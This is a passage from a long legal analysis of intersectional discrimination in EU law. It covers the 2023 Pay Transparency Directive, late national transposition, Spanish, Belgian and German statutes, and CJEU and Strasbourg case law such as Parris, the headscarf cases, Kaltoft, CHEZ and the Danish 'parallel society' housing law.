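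If Samira wins, she must receive her back pay in full, which comes to €5,400 for a year of 1,800 hours. Compensation must also cover lost opportunities, non-material damage and damage from "other relevant factors which may include intersectional discrimination", and Member States may not cap it in advance. When authorities set a penalty, they must take into account any relevant aggravating factors, which may also include intersectional discrimination. Trade unions, equality bodies and associations with a legitimate interest can act for her with her approval. Recital 48 recommends claims on behalf of several workers, partly because discrimination on multiple grounds can be difficult to disentangle.

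### Limits on data, pay and sex

The problem would not show up in the company's official figures. Employers with at least 100 workers must eventually report their gender pay gap, and those with 250 or more must do so every year. If the average pay of women and men in the same category differs by at least 5 per cent, and the employer neither justifies nor corrects the difference within six months, it must carry out a joint assessment with the workers' representatives. The gap among the route planners is only 3 per cent, and at least 17 of the 50 women would have to be on the lower rate before it reached 5 per cent. The same dilution hid the young women in the hiring example.

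Under Article 3(3), the new definition does not oblige employers to gather data on any protected ground other than sex. This limit is reasonable, because many workers would not want to tell their employer their religion or sexual orientation. But it means that the directive recognises a form of discrimination that its reporting system cannot detect, so the evidence has to come from workers, unions or a court order. The directive requires Member States to let courts order an employer to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

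The definition applies only to pay, including bonuses, sick pay and occupational pensions. It does not cover hiring decisions, so it would not have helped Samira when the company refused her an interview. As an applicant, she could only have demanded information about the salary on offer and refused to disclose her previous pay. A person disadvantaged by a combination of age and sexual orientation, as Mr Parris was, cannot use the definition either, even in a dispute about an occupational pension.

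The directive covers employers who let software set wages or bonuses. They must give workers easy access to the criteria that determine pay, and the criteria must be objective and gender-neutral. But if a learned model set lower pay for people who logged in late at night, the definition would cover them only if late logins were a proxy for sex combined with another listed ground.

### Late transposition

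Member States had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a tracker by a company that sells pay-equity software, only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta met the deadline. Greece passed its law in July, and most of its provisions took effect on 1 November. Lithuania has postponed some duties until the end of the year, including the requirement that employers' pay systems comply.

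In mid-September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* counted 22 countries that had not fully transposed the Pay Transparency Directive. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had transposed it in part. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any country. Sweden has paused its preparations and wants to renegotiate the directive, while Estonia's economy minister would rather pay a fine than add to the burden on businesses. In Austria, five federal states have rules for their own public services, but Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* reported on 20 November that there was no federal draft, so no private employer was covered.

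The Dutch parliament has scheduled its debate for January 2027. Under general EU law, a worker like Samira cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company, but she can enforce it against a public employer if the provision is clear and unconditional. Now that the deadline has passed, the Dutch courts must also interpret existing Dutch equality law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The treaty's rule on equal pay binds private employers, but it mentions only male and female workers, so Samira would have to persuade the court that it also covers a combination of grounds.

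### The directives of 2024

Three directives adopted in May 2024 also refer to intersectional discrimination, but none gives individuals a new claim for compensation on combined grounds.

Member States have until June 2027 to transpose Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence. Authorities that assess a victim's need for protection must consider whether she experiences intersectional discrimination. States must also provide specific support to such victims if they are at heightened risk. The directive defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with any ground in the Charter's open list, so a victim's language or property could count as well as her ethnic origin. The legislature could adopt a broad definition more easily here because it determines what help a victim receives and does not expose employers or landlords to new claims.

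Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment and assist victims of discrimination. Directive 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work, and Directive 2024/1499 covers most other EU equality rules. Both encourage equality bodies to pay attention to intersectional discrimination. In practice, a claimant may get help from an institution that has the resources to gather evidence and the right to submit observations to a court. The preambles also call for equality bodies to have the staff and technical means to examine automated systems. Member states had until June 2026 to implement both directives.

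### Spain, Belgium and Germany

National legislatures could recognise intersectional discrimination without waiting for the EU. The Council of Europe study sorts the laws of its member states by whether they recognise it explicitly or implicitly, or whether recognition is only latent in the statute. Implicit recognition can come through a provision on "multiple discrimination" or through a general ban on discrimination that leaves room for combinations of grounds.

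Spain's Law 15/2022, for example, explicitly covers combined grounds. It defines multiple discrimination as discrimination on two or more grounds, simultaneously or consecutively, and intersectional discrimination as a specific form that arises when several grounds coincide or interact. The list of grounds is open, ending with any other personal or social condition or circumstance. A woman could combine her sex with her socio-economic situation, a ground that the Spanish law names but the EU directives do not. Courts must also consider the interaction of grounds when they assess moral damage.

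In June 2023, Belgium amended its three federal equality acts and distinguished cumulative from intersectional discrimination. Discrimination is cumulative if several grounds add up but remain separable, and intersectional if they interact and become inseparable. Legal theory makes a similar distinction between additive and intersectional discrimination. The reform makes it clear to claimants that both types are unlawful, although a judge may still need to decide which type a case involves.

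Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) took a more indirect approach in 2006. Under section 4, when someone treats a person differently on several grounds, the act's exceptions justify the treatment only if the justification extends to all of those grounds. Suppose an employer rejects a 58-year-old woman because he wants neither older staff nor women in the post. He may have a good argument on age, because the law allows age limits relatively freely, but section 4 requires him to justify the difference by sex as well.

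Section 4 addresses a concern raised in the Council of Europe study, that courts might apply the weakest standard to the whole combination. Spain has a similar rule. But section 4 applies only after the claimant has shown that several grounds led to the decision, and it does not explain how she can prove this or whom she should compare herself with. Its wording also refers only to the act's listed exceptions, and the justification for indirect discrimination is in a different section. I would therefore place it with implicit recognition through multiple discrimination. It is a useful rule about defences but offers little help with proof.

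The German government wants to reform the act for its twentieth anniversary. The Bundestag held the first reading in June 2026, and its legal affairs committee heard experts on 5 October. The draft would give people four months instead of two to assert a claim. Stein (2026) argues in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage* that selective changes of this kind miss the core of the problem for employees. Von Stosch (2026) finds in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* that the draft only partly achieves its aims of protecting people more effectively, strengthening enforcement and settling open questions of interpretation.

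Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition software did not recognise him. Such software makes more errors with groups under-represented in its training data. The omission also limits the effect of section 4. If a learned model gives lower scores only to women of Moroccan origin, an applicant has to show that several grounds led to her rejection, but she usually cannot see the model or the other applicants' scores. Spain's law does address algorithms, though only mildly, by directing public authorities to promote ones that minimise bias and are transparent, where this is technically feasible.

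### Two readings of the 2023 definition

The 2023 definition covers only pay, so its effect elsewhere depends on what it implies about the older directives. It may confirm that they always covered combined grounds, or it may imply that they did not and that the legislature had to add the concept.

Recital 25 suggests that the 2023 directive confirms existing law. It says the directive should "clarify" that courts can take a combination of grounds into account, "thus removing any doubt that may exist" under the existing legal framework. A legislature that thought it was creating a new prohibition would hardly have chosen those words. The rest of Article 3(2) also supports this reading, since it largely restates existing law. Harassment, instructions to discriminate and unfavourable treatment related to pregnancy already counted as discrimination under the 2006 directive on sex equality at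 work. Article 26 also applies the new rules on compensation and penalties to equal pay claims under the 2006 directive. Howard relies on the 2023 definition, among other arguments, when she urges the Court to accept combined grounds under all the equality directives.

One argument for the opposite reading is that intersectional discrimination is the only item on the list that no earlier directive had defined. Article 3(2) also applies only "for the purposes of this Directive". If every combination was already unlawful, it seems odd to define only those that include sex. And the Parliament and Council cannot settle the meaning of the 2000 directives in a recital to another law, particularly as the Council adopted those directives alone and unanimously.

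The restriction to sex is weaker evidence about the meaning of the older directives than it looks, because the legal basis explains it. Article 157(3) concerns equality between men and women, so a definition covering age and sexual orientation without sex would have been hard to base on it. The objection about authority is stronger, because a recital records what the legislature of 2023 believed about the earlier law, and that belief may have been wrong.

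The argument for confirmation is therefore strongest where sex is one of the grounds and the dispute is about work, as in Samira's rejected application. The 2006 directive covers recruitment as well as pay, and it would be strange if a combination of sex and ethnic origin counted when the company set her wage but not when it decided whether to interview her. For a combination such as religion and ethnic origin, a national judge could use the 2023 definition only by analogy and would still have to reconcile it with *Parris*.

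## What the courts have decided on combined grounds

David Parris became a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin in 1972 and joined its pension scheme. Under the scheme, a member's widow or widower received two-thirds of the member's pension for life, but only if the couple had married before the member turned 60 or retired, whichever came first. According to Kliemt.blog, a German employment law site, a survivor who had married the member later got a reduced pension for five years, and only if the member died within five years of retiring.

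Parris was born in April 1946 and had been with his male partner for more than 30 years. The UK introduced civil partnerships in December 2005, four months before he turned 60, but a partnership registered there at that time would have had no effect in Ireland until 2011. He registered a partnership in the UK in 2009. Ireland introduced civil partnerships on 1 January 2011, when he was 64, and recognised his UK partnership that year, but Irish law did not allow the recognition to be backdated. Ireland opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2015.

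So no gay or lesbian member born before 1951 could secure the full pension for a same-sex partner. Trinity refused Parris's request, the Irish Equality Tribunal dismissed his complaint, and he appealed to the Labour Court, which sent the Court of Justice three questions. It asked whether the rule discriminated on grounds of sexual orientation, if not, whether it discriminated on grounds of age, and if not, whether it discriminated through the combined effect of the two. According to Schiek's *Intersektionelle Diskriminierung vor dem Europäischen Gerichtshof* (2017), no national court had asked the Court about combined grounds before.

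### Kokott's opinion and the Court's judgment

In many cases an Advocate General, a member of the Court who does not vote on the judgment, proposes a solution before the judges decide. In June 2016 Advocate General Juliane Kokott proposed deciding all three questions in Parris's favour, but in November a chamber of five judges decided all three against him.

The Court and Advocate General Kokott agreed that the rule did not discriminate directly on grounds of sexual orientation. It did not mention orientation, and a woman whom Parris married after turning 60 would not have received the pension either. They disagreed about indirect discrimination. Kokott reasoned that Irish law had "universally barred" gay employees born before 1951 from meeting the condition, while their heterosexual colleagues could take a survivor's pension for granted. The only justification she could see was stopping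 members in poor health from marrying late to secure someone a pension. She tested whether the rule was suitable, necessary and proportionate for that purpose, and found it unjustified.

The Court relied on recital 22 of the Employment Equality Directive, which says the Directive does not affect national laws on marital status "and the benefits dependent thereon". It found that Parris missed the condition because Ireland recognised no partnerships when he turned 60 and the scheme had no transitional rule for older gay members. Member States may decide whether to recognise same-sex couples, and from when. EU law therefore did not require Ireland to recognise partnerships earlier, backdate its law or add a transitional rule to the scheme, and the Court found no indirect discrimination.

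Kokott had already answered this argument, which Trinity, the UK government and the European Commission had all raised. Parris wanted a future benefit that matched his present marital status, and was not asking Ireland to change his past status. Tryfonidou, an EU lawyer, argued in 2016 that the Court could have left Ireland's starting date alone and required only an exception for members who had been legally unable to marry in time. Wintemute (2017), in *Same-sex survivor pensions in the CJEU (Parris) and the UKSC (Walker)*, calls the judgment an error and points out that other judges had required such exceptions. The European Court of Human Rights did so in 2016 for a same-sex partner's residence permit, and the Court of Justice had in effect done so in 2004 for an employee's transgender partner.

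Kokott and the Court both found a difference in treatment based on age. Article 6(2) of the directive allows occupational pension schemes to set ages for joining or for receiving retirement benefits. Kokott thought this exception did not apply, because Trinity's rule set an age for marrying and exceptions to equal treatment should be read narrowly. The Court held that the rule set an age for entitlement to an old-age benefit, so the difference was not discrimination. Schiek criticises most of the judgment but finds the Court more convincing than Kokott on this point.

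Kokott analysed the combination in paragraphs 149 to 159 of her opinion, having already written in paragraph 4 that the judgment would "reflect real life only if it duly analyses the combination". EU law had no express provision on combined grounds. She argued that a directive forbidding discrimination on each listed ground must also forbid it on several together, and that the interests of the disadvantaged employees should then weigh more heavily in the proportionality test. She concluded that the rule discriminated indirectly on the combined grounds. Howard notes an inconsistency in a footnote, where Kokott described the case as one in which neither factor discriminated by itself, although she had just found that both did.

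The Court answered the third question in 19 lines, by Schiek's count. It held that discrimination may be based on several grounds, but that a court can find "no new category of discrimination resulting from the combination" when discrimination on the separate grounds "has not been established".

### What the sentence on combined effect rules out

The Court held that a rule which discriminates neither on ground A nor on ground B does not discriminate on A and B together. Every case of combined discrimination must therefore include discrimination on at least one ground taken alone. A court can still find discrimination on both grounds, or on one ground made worse by the other, and can take this into account when it sets compensation, but the combination does not determine whether the claim succeeds.

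How much this matters depends on why the single-ground claims failed. In *DeGraffenreid*, the American case about Black women at General Motors, they failed because the court compared groups so broad that the comparison hid the harm. In *Parris* the harm was visible, but the age claim failed because the directive permits certain age limits, and the sexual orientation claim failed because the Court considered marriage law a matter for Ireland. On a narrow reading, the Court held only that a claimant cannot avoid these two legal limits by combining the grounds.

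The formal ruling supports the narrow reading, since it covers a rule "such as" the one in the Irish case. The reasoning does not support it, because the Court concludes there in general terms that a rule which discriminates on neither ground "cannot produce" discrimination on the combination, and does not mention exemptions. Tryfonidou takes this as an express rejection of the category, and Schiek calls *Parris* the Court's "DeGraffenreid moment". The comparison is fair as to the outcome, though the two courts reached it by different reasoning.

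Even on the narrow reading, the result is hard to defend, because an exemption for age limits does not justify disadvantaging gay people. The exemption in Article 6(2) does not apply where an age limit leads to sex discrimination. Schiek would apply the rule in section 4 of Germany's equality act, which requires a justification to cover every ground involved.

### What a comparison on both grounds would have found

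Suppose Trinity's scheme had 1,000 members, of whom 50 were gay or lesbian, and a fifth of the 50 and a fifth of the other 950 were born before 1951. The table counts the members who could not legally have married or registered a partnership in time with someone of the sex they were attracted to.

| | Born before 1951 | Born 1951 or later | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
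| Heterosexual | 0 of 190 (0%) | 0 of 760 (0%) | 0 of 950 (0%) |
| All members | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0 of 800 (0%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

If we compare members by orientation alone, the rule disadvantages 20 per cent of gay members and none of the others. If we compare them by age alone, it disadvantages 5 per cent of older members and none of the younger ones. If we compare older gay members with the other 990, it disadvantages 100 per cent of the older gay members and none of the rest. Tryfonidou likewise describes the rule as treating gay people born before 1951, and only them, worse than everyone else.

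Schiek objects to Kokott's finding of discrimination on sexual orientation alone. Ireland has a young population, so most of its gay employees were probably under 60 in 2011 and the rule no longer put them at a disadvantage. She therefore thinks only the combination of age and orientation explains the case. But a rule can discriminate indirectly without harming most of a group. In the table, it bars a fifth of the gay members and none of the others, which many courts would accept as a particular disadvantage. Kokott's finding seems defensible, and the combined comparison shows how severe the harm was and who bore it.

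The comparison would also have made the rule harder to justify. In Schiek's view, the defendants would have had to show that the scheme could reach its financial aims only by excluding openly gay members above a certain age, which would have been difficult because there were so few of them. But the comparison would not have removed the obstacle of recital 22, because a court that attributes the disadvantage to Irish marriage law would do so whether it was 20 per cent or 100 per cent. Parris needed the Court to read that recital as Kokott did, and recognition of combined grounds alone would probably not have won him the case.

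### The headscarf cases

Between 2017 and 2023 the Court decided six cases about employers who forbade Muslim women to wear headscarves at work, and it treated all six as cases about religion. Scholars regard such bans as a textbook example of intersectional discrimination, because they mostly affect women from ethnic minorities.

In *Achbita*, a Belgian case against the security company G4S, Kokott considered sex and ethnic origin and dismissed both, since the ban could affect men as much as women and did not seem to burden any particular ethnic group. In *Bougnaoui*, a French case decided on the same day in March 2017, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston observed that religious dress is not limited to one religion or one gender. Both points are true of religious dress in general, but they do not show which employees lose their jobs under a ban.

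The Court of Justice treated sex more oddly in *WABE and Müller* (2021). WABE runs nurseries in Germany, and one of its employees argued that the ban discriminated against her on grounds of religion, sex and ethnic origin. The German court asked about religion and sex but not ethnic origin. The Court of Justice declined to consider sex, because the Employment Equality Directive does not cover it and the German court had supplied too few facts. Yet in the next paragraph it accepted that the ban disadvantaged people on grounds of religion, because statistically it concerned "almost exclusively female workers" who wore a headscarf.

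Howard argues that a rule affecting almost only women is also indirect sex discrimination, under a test the Court has used since 1986. But most nursery staff are women, so almost any rule in a nursery affects mostly women. A judge would therefore have to compare the shares of female and male staff whom the ban affects. Howard's argument would be much stronger in a mixed workforce, such as a supermarket's.

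Two later cases had the same result. In *LF* (2022), about a refused internship, the Belgian tribunal rejected the sex discrimination claim for lack of facts before referring the case to the Court. Advocate General Laila Medina nevertheless called "double discrimination" a real possibility. In *OP* (2023), another Belgian tribunal asked whether a municipal ban might be disguised sex discrimination. The Court declared that question inadmissible because the tribunal had not explained its relevance or mentioned the directive on sex equality at work.

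Part of the explanation is procedural, because sex, religion and ethnic origin are in three different directives, and a claimant's lawyer has to plead each ground and bring evidence for it. Tryfonidou notes that lawyers therefore usually pick the single ground with the best prospects. But the Court may give guidance on provisions the national court has not mentioned, as it recalled in *Achbita*, and Howard concludes that in *OP* it did not wish to do so.

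Adding a sex discrimination claim would not automatically have won these cases. The Court allows a ban if it covers all visible signs of belief, is applied consistently and, in private companies, is limited to staff who deal with customers. An employer can also justify indirect sex discrimination. But a judge would have to weigh the exclusion of Muslim women from a large class of jobs against the employer's wish to look neutral, and Kokott's stricter test would give that exclusion extra weight. Schiek (2018), in *On uses, mis-uses and non-uses of intersectionality before the Court of Justice*, thinks the Court missed a pervasive exclusion based on gender and on the race that others ascribe to these women. She proposes organising discrimination law around gender, race and disability.

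National courts have sometimes considered combined grounds. In 2020 the Austrian Constitutional Court struck down a ban on headscarves in school for girls under ten. According to the Council of Europe study, the judges considered the girls' age, sex and religion together.

### EB and comparisons within a group

*EB* (2019) shows how much a single ground can cover. An old sanction had reduced a former police officer's pension, and the Court told the Austrian court to work out what the pension would have been without any discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation.

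This helps people in Samira's position. The old law's harsher treatment applied to gay men but not to lesbians, yet the Court still found discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. A rule can therefore discriminate on a ground even if it harms only some of the people the ground protects. Xenidis, whom Howard quotes, sees *EB* as a case in which the Court built the intersection into its comparison without naming it.

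The Court did something similar at the justification stage in *Odar* (2012). A company's redundancy formula gave less to older workers who could draw an early disability pension. The Court accepted the difference based on age but not the one based on disability, partly because the risks that severely disabled people face grow as they approach retirement. Disability decided the case, but age made the harm look more serious. Xenidis argued in 2018 that the Court's earlier cases on several grounds contained possible routes to recognising intersectional discrimination, despite *Parris*.

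Since 2019 the Court has also compared people within a protected group. In *Cresco* it objected to an Austrian law that gave a paid Good Friday holiday only to members of certain churches. In *VL* (2021) a Polish hospital paid an allowance to disabled workers who had handed in their disability certificates after a certain date, but not to a colleague who had done so earlier. The Court held that this could be discrimination even though the workers who got the allowance were disabled too, because the directive would protect people less if it ignored discrimination among disabled workers.

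Such comparisons probably would not have helped Parris, though Howard thinks they would, since older gay people are especially vulnerable among gay people. If a court compares older gay members with younger ones, the difference is age, and Article 6(2) excuses it. The comparison that would have helped him is with heterosexual members of his own age.

The newer cases are more useful to Samira. Suppose the manager, or a model that uses sex and ethnic origin directly, marks down only women of Moroccan origin. She can claim sex discrimination by comparing herself with a man of Moroccan origin, and ethnic discrimination by comparing herself with a woman of Dutch origin. After *EB* and *VL*, the company can hardly defend itself by arguing that it treats other women and other people of Moroccan origin well. If either claim succeeds, *Parris* is not an obstacle.

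Her position is weaker if the software uses only neutral features, such as postcodes and career breaks. She must then plead indirect discrimination, and the favourable treatment of other women narrows the gap between women and men. If the gaps for sex and for ethnic origin are both too small to count, *Parris* seems to rule out a claim based on the gap for women of Moroccan origin.

### The human rights court in Strasbourg

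The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 14, which has an open list of grounds, and it has been readier to look at the whole situation. In *B.S. v Spain* (2012), a Nigerian-born woman who worked as a prostitute complained that police officers in Mallorca had beaten and racially insulted her. The Court found that Spain had not investigated properly and that its courts had also breached Article 14 by ignoring the particular vulnerability of an African woman working as a prostitute. It reached the Article 14 finding without examining how the police treated African men or white prostitutes.

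*Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v Portugal* (2017) concerned a stereotype that depended on both sex and age. A botched operation had left a woman unable to have normal sexual relations. Portugal's Supreme Administrative Court reduced her damages, partly because she had been 50 at the time and had two children, and the court considered sexual relations less important at that age. The European Court of Human Rights compared her case with two Portuguese cases about men in their fifties with similar injuries, in which the courts had not reasoned this way. By five votes to two, it found discrimination based on sex and age.

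The most recent case, *F.M. and Others v Russia* (December 2024), concerned five women from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan whom shop owners in Moscow had held and exploited at various times between 2002 and 2016. The owners took their passports, paid them nothing and beat them. Several of the women were raped, and two had their children taken away. The Russian authorities received repeated reports but never opened a criminal investigation. The Court found a breach of the ban on slavery and forced labour. It also found, for the first time, a breach of Article 14 taken together with that ban.

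Stoyanova (2025) traces the reasoning on discrimination in *F.M. and Others v Russia*. The judges took their test from domestic violence cases, in which a state discriminates if its authorities repeatedly condone violence in a way that reflects a discriminatory attitude, even without intent. They reasoned that trafficking affects women disproportionately, that undocumented migrants are afraid to approach the police, and that Russia did not recognise the rights of trafficking victims. The five applicants, all women, had suffered the kind of abuse that the authorities generally tolerated against "female foreign migrant workers in an irregular situation". The applicants used the word "intersectional" in their arguments and the judges did not, but the Council of Europe study still counts the case as recognition of intersectional discrimination.

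In *F.M. and Others v. Russia* (2024), a single-ground test might well have defeated the claim about sex. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment also records statements by two male workers from Kazakhstan, who described unpaid work and confiscated passports. One of them reported regular beatings. Russia could have argued that the owners treated men and women alike, but the Court did not require a comparator, so this argument never became decisive.

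The group in *F.M.* also includes irregular immigration status, which EU directives do not protect. Under a closed list of protected grounds, the women could have combined sex with ethnic origin but not with their lack of papers. However, all three judgments are about what a state owed to people under its authority, and two involve extreme violence, so they do not easily transfer to a dispute with a private employer. Russia left the Convention system in 2022, so the women are unlikely to receive the €52,000 to €78,000 that the Court awarded them.

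### Two rules that discriminate only together

Case C-320/25, now before the Court of Justice, concerns a combination of rules rather than of grounds. The Italian police reject applicants whose tattoos are visible in uniform, and women's ceremonial uniform consists of a skirt and court shoes. A woman with a small flower tattooed on her left calf therefore failed the selection, while a man with the same tattoo would have passed. The CJEU's press release of 3 September, *The combined application of the rule prohibiting visible tattoos and the requirement* (2026), summarises the opinion of Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta.

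Ćapeta considers this direct discrimination on grounds of sex, because the two rules applied together treat women worse. She rejects the Italian government's defence that officers must be able to take part in ceremonies. Ceremonies are a small part of police work, women already wear trousers on operational duty, and a senior officer may allow a woman to wear them at a ceremony too. The judges have not yet ruled, and her opinion does not bind them.

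The case involves one protected ground and two rules, so a win for the applicant would not overturn *Parris*, but its method is still relevant to that judgment. Parris also lost his pension through the combination of two rules, the scheme's age limit and Ireland's late recognition of same-sex couples. The Court attributed the harm to Irish law, which it then treated as beyond its review. Ćapeta instead considers the rules' combined effect on the applicant. The Court could follow her and still distinguish the two cases, because the directive on sex equality at work has no recital that protects rules about skirts.

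### Revisiting Parris or leaving it to legislators

Howard wants the Court to overrule *Parris* and gives five reasons: the definition of intersectional discrimination in the Pay Transparency Directive, the EU institutions' wider interest in the subject, the peculiar facts of the case, the purpose of the directives, and the new comparisons within groups.

These reasons differ in strength. The institutions' policy statements are not binding, and the 2023 definition can support either side. Comparisons within groups help some claimants win on a single ground, so overruling *Parris* is less urgent for them. The case's unusual facts are a stronger argument, although strictly they are a reason to limit the judgment to those facts rather than to overrule it.

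The strongest argument is from text and purpose. Atrey, in a 2018 article quoted by Howard, points out that the Employment Equality Directive does not require a claimant to prove each ground individually. It forbids discrimination "on any of the grounds", and combining two listed grounds adds no new ground to the closed list. The lack of a definition need not stop the Court either. Schiek recalls that the Court recognised indirect sex discrimination long before any legislation defined it. It has also protected people who suffer because of someone else's disability or ethnic origin, a form of discrimination that the directives do not mention.

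One argument for leaving the matter to legislators is that the directives have different exemptions. A court that accepts a claim on age and sex must decide which directive's exemptions apply, a question that the Spanish and German legislatures answered in their statutes. EU legislators have so far defined intersectional discrimination only for combinations that include sex, and a judgment extending it to all combinations would go beyond what they have agreed. Employers could also fairly complain that they had relied on a clear ruling.

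Much of this is a reason for the Court to rule carefully rather than not at all. Only legislators can extend the directives to new areas of life, but the Court can correct its interpretation of them in *Parris* without new legislation. The governments have been unable to agree on the 2008 proposal for 18 years, so leaving the matter to them may leave it unresolved.

National courts can recognise combined grounds themselves, since the directives only set a minimum. As early as 2002, Ireland's Labour Court rejected the idea that claimants must prove each ground separately. In 2006 an Irish tribunal upheld a young woman's equal pay claim on grounds of sex and age by comparing her with older men. In Britain, the Supreme Court accepted a white man as the comparator for a woman of Sri Lankan origin in 2012, although the Court of Appeal had taken a stricter approach in an earlier case. In Austria,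 by contrast, claimants are still expected to prove each ground. The Council of Europe study found no clear principle behind these differences, and having a statute on combined grounds did not reliably predict how judges would decide.

The Court of Justice can revisit the question only when a national court refers a suitable case. Its Grand Chamber of 15 judges could then depart from the earlier ruling by five judges. A dispute about pensions or age limits would raise the old exemptions again. A better test would be a neutral recruitment rule that excludes women of Moroccan origin but produces only small gaps for women as a whole and for people of Moroccan origin as a whole. The Court could not then rely on recital 22 or on the lenient rules about age.

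## What the courts have decided on groups outside the list

Sonia Chacón Navas worked for a catering company in Spain and had been on sick leave for more than seven months when it dismissed her in 2004. The company gave no reason, admitted that the dismissal was unlawful and offered compensation. She wanted her job back, so she argued that the company had discriminated against her for being ill. The Spanish court asked the Court of Justice whether sickness counts as a disability under the Employment Equality Directive and, if not, whether judges could add sickness to the protected grounds.

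In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court held that sickness alone is not a disability under the Employment Equality Directive, nor a separate protected ground. The legislature had chosen the word "disability", which the Court defined as an impairment that hinders someone's working life and will probably last a long time. The Court also held that judges could not extend the directive "by analogy" beyond the grounds it lists.

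### Obesity as a disability

Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, had looked after children in his home for the municipality of Billund for about 15 years when it dismissed him in 2010. The municipality cited a fall in the number of children, but his obesity had come up at the dismissal meeting. In *Kaltoft* (2014) the Court held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity, and that obesity is not in itself a disability. It can count as one, however, if it causes a long-term limitation, such as reduced mobility, that hinders a person from working on equal terms with others, whether or not the person contributed to the condition.

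An unlisted group therefore has protection only as far as a court can treat its characteristic as a listed ground. In *Kaltoft* this depended on whether the man's weight limited him at work. The Danish court decided in 2016 that it had not, so he lost. The result is awkward because an employer who dismisses a capable worker out of dislike for fat people may breach no directive, and a worker who copes well has a weaker claim than one who struggles.

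By the same reasoning, some members of a machine-created group could claim discrimination and others could not. If a model marks down everyone with a two-year gap in their employment record, an applicant who spent those years having cancer treatment may be able to claim indirect discrimination on grounds of disability, but one who spent them sailing round the world cannot, although both received the same low score.

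### Country of birth and a Roma district

The Court has interpreted "ethnic origin" narrowly. Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina and had been a Danish citizen since 2000. When he and his partner applied for a car loan, the lender, Jyske Finans, asked him for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, but did not ask his Danish-born partner for it.

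In *Jyske Finans* (2017) the Court found no direct discrimination, because a country of birth does not by itself reveal an ethnic origin and no state has only one ethnic group. It also found no indirect discrimination, because nobody had shown that the rule disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin. That finding made it easier to disadvantage many minorities at once than just one. *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (Math, 2026) lists a similar result in *Maniero* (2018), where a rule about a particular degree was not shown to affect any ethnic group more than others.

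*CHEZ* (2015) had a different outcome, although the company singled out customers only by address. A Bulgarian electricity supplier put the meters in a mainly Roma district on pylons six to seven metres up, where customers could not easily read them, while meters in other districts hung at about 1.7 metres. Ms Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained of ethnic discrimination. The Court held that the directive protects anyone who suffers because of a listed ground, even if they do not belong to the ethnic group concerned. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. The company had asserted that Roma were mainly responsible for tampering with meters, and a national court could treat such remarks as evidence.

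Neither an address nor a country of birth is an ethnic origin. The two cases differed in the evidence about why the company had picked that district. A court could therefore treat a postcode in a learned model like the address or like the country of birth, depending on whether a developer had included it to avoid Roma customers.

### Carers of disabled people

Carers are not on the list either, but some of them can rely on another person's disability. Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, said that her employer had called her lazy when she asked for time off to look after her disabled son, and had treated parents of non-disabled children better. In *Coleman* (2008) the Court held that the ban on direct discrimination and harassment covered her, because the directive forbids worse treatment based on disability even when the victim is not the disabled person.

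*Bervidi* (September 2025) extended this to indirect discrimination. An Italian station operator with a severely disabled son had asked for fixed morning shifts. The Court held that neutral working rules can indirectly discriminate against such a carer, and that her employer must make reasonable adjustments unless they would be a disproportionate burden. A scheduling model that penalises people who can work only in the mornings could now give a parent like her a claim. A parent of a toddler who isn't disabled would have to rely on another ground, usually sex.

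### The Danish category of non-Western residents

In all these cases, the claim started from a single fact, such as weight, birthplace or address. Denmark's public housing law instead uses a category built from several facts. The CJEU's Grand Chamber considered that law in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (18 December 2025).

The Danish law has four social criteria for housing estates, concerning work or education, criminal convictions, schooling and income. An estate that meets at least two is a "vulnerable" area. If more than half its residents are also "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries", it is a "parallel society" (officially a "ghetto" until 2021), and after five years it becomes a "transformation area" (formerly a "hard ghetto"). The landlord and the municipality must then plan to reduce public family housing to at most 40 per cent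 of all homes in the area by 2030. They can do this by selling or demolishing buildings, and tenants may lose their leases.

The share of non-Western residents is therefore decisive. An estate where the share is 49 per cent needs no plan even if it meets all four social criteria, while an estate where it is 51 per cent needs one if it meets only two.

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, defined the category. An immigrant is someone born abroad who has no parent who is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark. A descendant is someone born in Denmark who likewise has no such parent, or whose parents were born in Denmark and became Danish but both kept a foreign nationality. The Western countries are the EU states, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, five European microstates, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All others are non-Western. The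 definitions work out like this for some imaginary residents:

| Resident | Classification |
|---|---|
| Born in Turkey to Turkish parents, now a Danish citizen | Non-Western immigrant |
| Born in Copenhagen, Danish citizen, parents born in Lebanon and now Danish | Non-Western descendant |
| Born in Denmark, parents also born there and Danish, but both still Turkish citizens too | Non-Western descendant |
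| Born in Brazil, mother Danish and born in Denmark | Danish origin |
| Born in Canada to Canadian parents | Western immigrant |

The disputes concerned two estates, Ringparken in Slagelse and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen. In Ringparken, 55.6 per cent of residents were in the category. A housing association there sold 136 homes and ended 17 leases because the tenants did not meet conditions on income and criminal record. Five of those tenants resisted. In Mjølnerparken, about 80 per cent of residents were in the category, and 11 tenants challenged the plan to sell two blocks. All 11 were Danish citizens, and nine had lived there for more than 20 years.

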